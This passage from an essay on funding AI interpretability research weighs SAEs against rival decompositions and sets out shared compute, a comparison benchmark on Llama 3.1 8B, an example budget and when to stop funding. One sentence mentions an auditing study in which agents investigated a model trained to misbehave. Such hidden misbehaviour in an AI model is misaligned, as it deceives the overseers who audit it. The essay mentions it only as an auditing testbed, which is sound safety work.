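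They do accept that a period of disagreement helps when a problem is hard. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025), a review of the field, likewise reports that diversity matters little for easy problems. It also describes exploration as a public good, because the person who tests an unpromising option bears the burden while everyone benefits from the result. This is a good reason for a funder to pay for exploration.

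Choosing between decompositions is probably a hard problem in this sense, because researchers have no known correct decomposition to check against, and some of the rivals have been tested by only a few groups. The risk in the model applies to SAEs too. Google DeepMind was right to publish its negative results, but if funders had responded by moving everyone off SAEs, nobody would have been left to find out whether the test had missed something.

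### Shared computing and model access

Some of the barriers are practical, and a US public programme already removes one of them. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers run experiments on large open-weight models for free. The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for it. HigherGov, which tracks US government awards, lists a four-year agreement that began in May 2024, with $6.2 million committed so far.

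*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to read or change. The NNsight library turns the program into a graph of operations and sends it to a server where the model is already running, so many people can share one copy. Users can also read gradients and parameters, according to the project page. NDIF therefore supports several kinds of decomposition, unlike a public suite of SAEs, which supports only one.

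NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* says the service keeps Llama 3.1 8B and 70B loaded and also offers Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. It also counts more than 110 papers that used NDIF or NNsight. Some may have used only the NNsight library on their own computers, so the figure doesn't show how much research depended on the shared servers.

NDIF is better suited to testing decompositions than to making them. It has one server with eight H200 chips and six servers with four older A40s each. If its H200 server processed DeepSeek R1 as fast as each of Goodfire's servers processed Kimi K2, harvesting 3 billion tokens would keep everyone else off it for about 60 hours. Researchers who want to train something large may do better with NAIRR, a US programme that shares computing among many fields. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that NAIRR has supported more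 than 600 research teams since 2024. Bruch (2026) describes a further $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR.

The main risk is that NDIF becomes another single point of dependence. Its current agreement is expected to end in 2028, and a small lab that has built its research around the service may not be able to afford a replacement. A second host, perhaps in Europe or Canada, would reduce that risk. Neither host would help with closed models, since the companies that own them would still have to provide the weights.

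### Public stores of activations

One organisation could also harvest activations from a popular model once and let everyone train on them. This would save other teams the engineering work and let them compare methods on the same text. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, storing four sites for three years would cost about $90,000 at Google Cloud's list price, compared with $2.3 million for all 108 sites. Cloud companies may charge extra for downloads, so a university computing centre might be a cheaper host.

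This option would favour SAEs and their relatives, though, because saved activations are enough to train an SAE but not to make a parameter decomposition or a Jacobian lens. A funder who paid only for stored activations would make the most popular family of methods even cheaper relative to its rivals. A small store for a few layers is probably worthwhile, but a complete one would be a poor use of money meant to increase diversity.

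### Several decompositions of one model

Kitcher's model assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, but researchers don't agree on what makes a decomposition correct. Developers often test their own methods on different models with different measures, so a funder can't easily compare the results. The money would be better spent applying several methods to one model and scoring them on the same tasks.

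Llama 3.1 8B would be a good choice. The Fudan team has released SAEs and transcoders for it, descriptions of all its neurons exist, and NDIF keeps it loaded. By the earlier estimates, a parameter decomposition would cost about $20,000 per run, and a cross-layer transcoder like ByteDance's about $14,000. Even with ten attempts at the parameter decomposition, computing would cost well under $300,000. Staff would cost several times as much.

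The tasks should have answers that the organisers know but the competitors don't. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used a task of this kind, in which AI agents investigated a model that had been trained to misbehave. Agents with the autoencoders did better than those with the baseline tools. The same test could include SAEs, neurons and parameter components. In other tasks, researchers could predict the effect of removing part of the model, or find a concept that nobody has told them to look for. Every task should also include a simple linear probe, since linear probes have already beaten SAEs at detecting known concepts.

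Each method's developers should tune their own entry, and another team should then try to reproduce the result. This would help settle disputes like the one over the Florida group's poor scores for Goodfire's method.

A ranking could end the competition too soon. Researchers may also design methods to win the chosen tasks, whether or not this improves their understanding of the model. The organisers could reduce both problems by replacing some tasks each year and promising that no team will lose its funding because of the first round.

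### A second producer

Replicating an existing dictionary costs less than developing a rival one. A second group could follow a published recipe with a different seed and different text, then report which latents reappear. Since training runs often produce different latents, this would help anyone who relies on a particular one. Chips for a second suite on an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $20,000.

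A regular programme in which an independent group retrains every widely used dictionary would be new, though the joint replication of Anthropic's method for tracing computations is a partial precedent.

A second producer that replicates the first one's work protects users if the first one stops or makes a mistake, but it does not add to the variety of methods. That protection can disappear if a large lab buys the second producer, as OpenAI considered doing with Goodfire. A university is a safer choice, and a grant could require that the data and code stay public if the group changes owners.

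### Time and places for people

Small teams need time more than chips. Parameter decomposition took 15 months to get from its first paper, on toy networks, to a small language model. A one-year grant would have run out before the team had a result that could persuade a sceptic. Funding three researchers for three years would cost $2.25 million, assuming $250,000 per researcher per year, including overheads. Some philanthropic funders already support individuals or small groups working on less common methods, so the proposal is mainly for longer grants.

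A team with a long grant may keep going just because it has the money. A review after 18 months would help, as long as the funder judges the team on what it has learned and doesn't expect it to beat SAEs by then.

Mentorship programmes could reserve a few places for methods that don't rely on sparse directions. MATS already has Sharkey's stream on parameter decomposition, but it depends on one mentor's interests. Eight reserved places would cost about $350,000 per cohort in stipends and computing at MATS's winter 2027 rates. It would be better to leave a place empty than to give it to a weak mentor, because a newcomer who spends months on an unpopular method may finish with no paper and few possible employers. Reserved places should come with a good chance of an extension, and perhaps with a second mentor who works on something more established.

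### Conditions on releasing results

Funders could also require grant recipients who train a dictionary on an open-weight model to publish the dictionary, the training code, a second dictionary trained from a different random seed, and the training settings that failed. This would cost little and let other groups check the work.

A reasonable condition for work on a closed model would be to release the code and a trained version for an open model, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did voluntarily. The producer could also report basic measures for the closed model, such as reconstruction error and agreement between seeds.

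This proposal is weak because funders have the least influence over the labs that give outsiders the least access. A foundation can set terms for a university, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't need its money to study their own models and could decline the grant. Conditions are more likely to work when the lab wants something in return, such as help from academic researchers or a public evaluation that customers will trust.

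### An example budget

A funder with $10 million to spend over three years could divide it like this, at the same assumed cost per researcher:

| Item | What it pays for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two small teams | Three researchers each for three years, on methods with different assumptions | $4.5 million |
| Comparison on Llama 3.1 8B | Four researchers for two years, plus $300,000 for chips | $2.3 million |
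| Reserved mentor places | Eight places in each of three cohorts | $1.0 million |
| Second producer | Two researchers for one year, plus $50,000 for chips | $0.55 million |
| Store of activations | Four sites for three years, plus one engineer for a year | $0.34 million |
| Reserve | Extensions, or a method that nobody has proposed yet | $1.3 million |

Nearly half of this goes to rival methods, a much larger share than B received in the worked example. The example divides the spending of a whole field, but a single funder only adds to what others already spend, including on SAEs. If a funder copied the ideal split in its own budget, the field as a whole would still spend too little on the rivals. For the same reason, funders should tell one another what they plan to support. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues more generally that a good division of research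 depends on institutions as well as individual incentives.

The grants to small teams are the least certain item, because good teams with an independent method may not exist. If only one such team applies, the funder should support it and keep the rest of the money.

### The case for concentration

A funder could reasonably object that this spreads money too thinly. Some projects are useful only at a large scale. Ten groups, each with a tenth of Google DeepMind's budget, could not have produced ten suites as useful as Gemma Scope 2. Once a large suite exists, thousands of people can use it at almost no extra cost.

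Shared dictionaries also make results comparable, and shared software saves everyone from writing the same viewer. A new decomposition may need its own tools before outsiders can judge it fairly. In the worked example, with no tools to build, B is worth some effort if its maximum chance of success is above about 7%. If B needs five researchers' work on tools, the threshold rises to about 18%. A field that funds every idea with a 10% chance would therefore waste effort if each needed its own tools.

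Besides grant money, weak methods take up reviewers' and mentors' time, and they can produce many papers about toy networks that nobody uses. Variety is valuable only if at least one of the alternatives has a realistic chance of working.

These are good arguments for concentrating production and infrastructure, but weaker ones for using a single method. One well-equipped organisation could train SAEs, a cross-layer transcoder and a parameter decomposition on the same model and text. Its results would be easier to compare than those of three separate producers, and it would need only one team for the difficult engineering. A funder worried about concentration of both production and method might accept a single producer for the comparison, if others could rerun it, and spend the savings on people with different ideas.

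### When to stop

Funders should decide what would count as failure before they spend the money. The worked example gives a rough guide. Treat 0.6 and 0.3 as the chances that A and B can work at all, and write c for either one. If n researchers have worked on a method without success, the chance that it can still work is

c e^(−n/20) / (1 − c + c e^(−n/20))

After 40 researchers have failed with A and 20 with B, the chances are 17% for A and 14% for B. A has lost most of its advantage because more people have tried it, so the next 60 researchers should divide almost equally, with about 33 on A and 27 on B. A funder who responded to these failures by cutting B, the smaller project, would be mistaken. But if another 20 researchers failed with B, its chance would fall to about 5%, and much more funding would be hard to justify.

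Real methods don't come with such numbers, but a funder can apply the same reasoning. For parameter decomposition, a fair test would give the developers enough time and compute to tune it on Llama 3.1 8B. If the components were still harder to recognise than transcoder latents, and gave no advantage in audits or in predicting the effects of edits, the funder should stop funding the method. A poor result from an outside group using untested settings would not be enough reason to stop.

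SAEs should face the same kind of test. If researchers can find unexpected concepts just as reliably using neurons and other tools that need no dictionary, funders should stop paying for new suites and pay only to maintain existing ones. Philanthropic funding should also end when a method no longer needs it, for example because companies train dictionaries to improve their own products.

Stopping a grant doesn't have to end all work on a method. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, including Alexander du Toit, went on developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did. A very small final payment would cover publishing the code, the trained parts and a clear account of what failed, which would let someone resume the work if the evidence changed.
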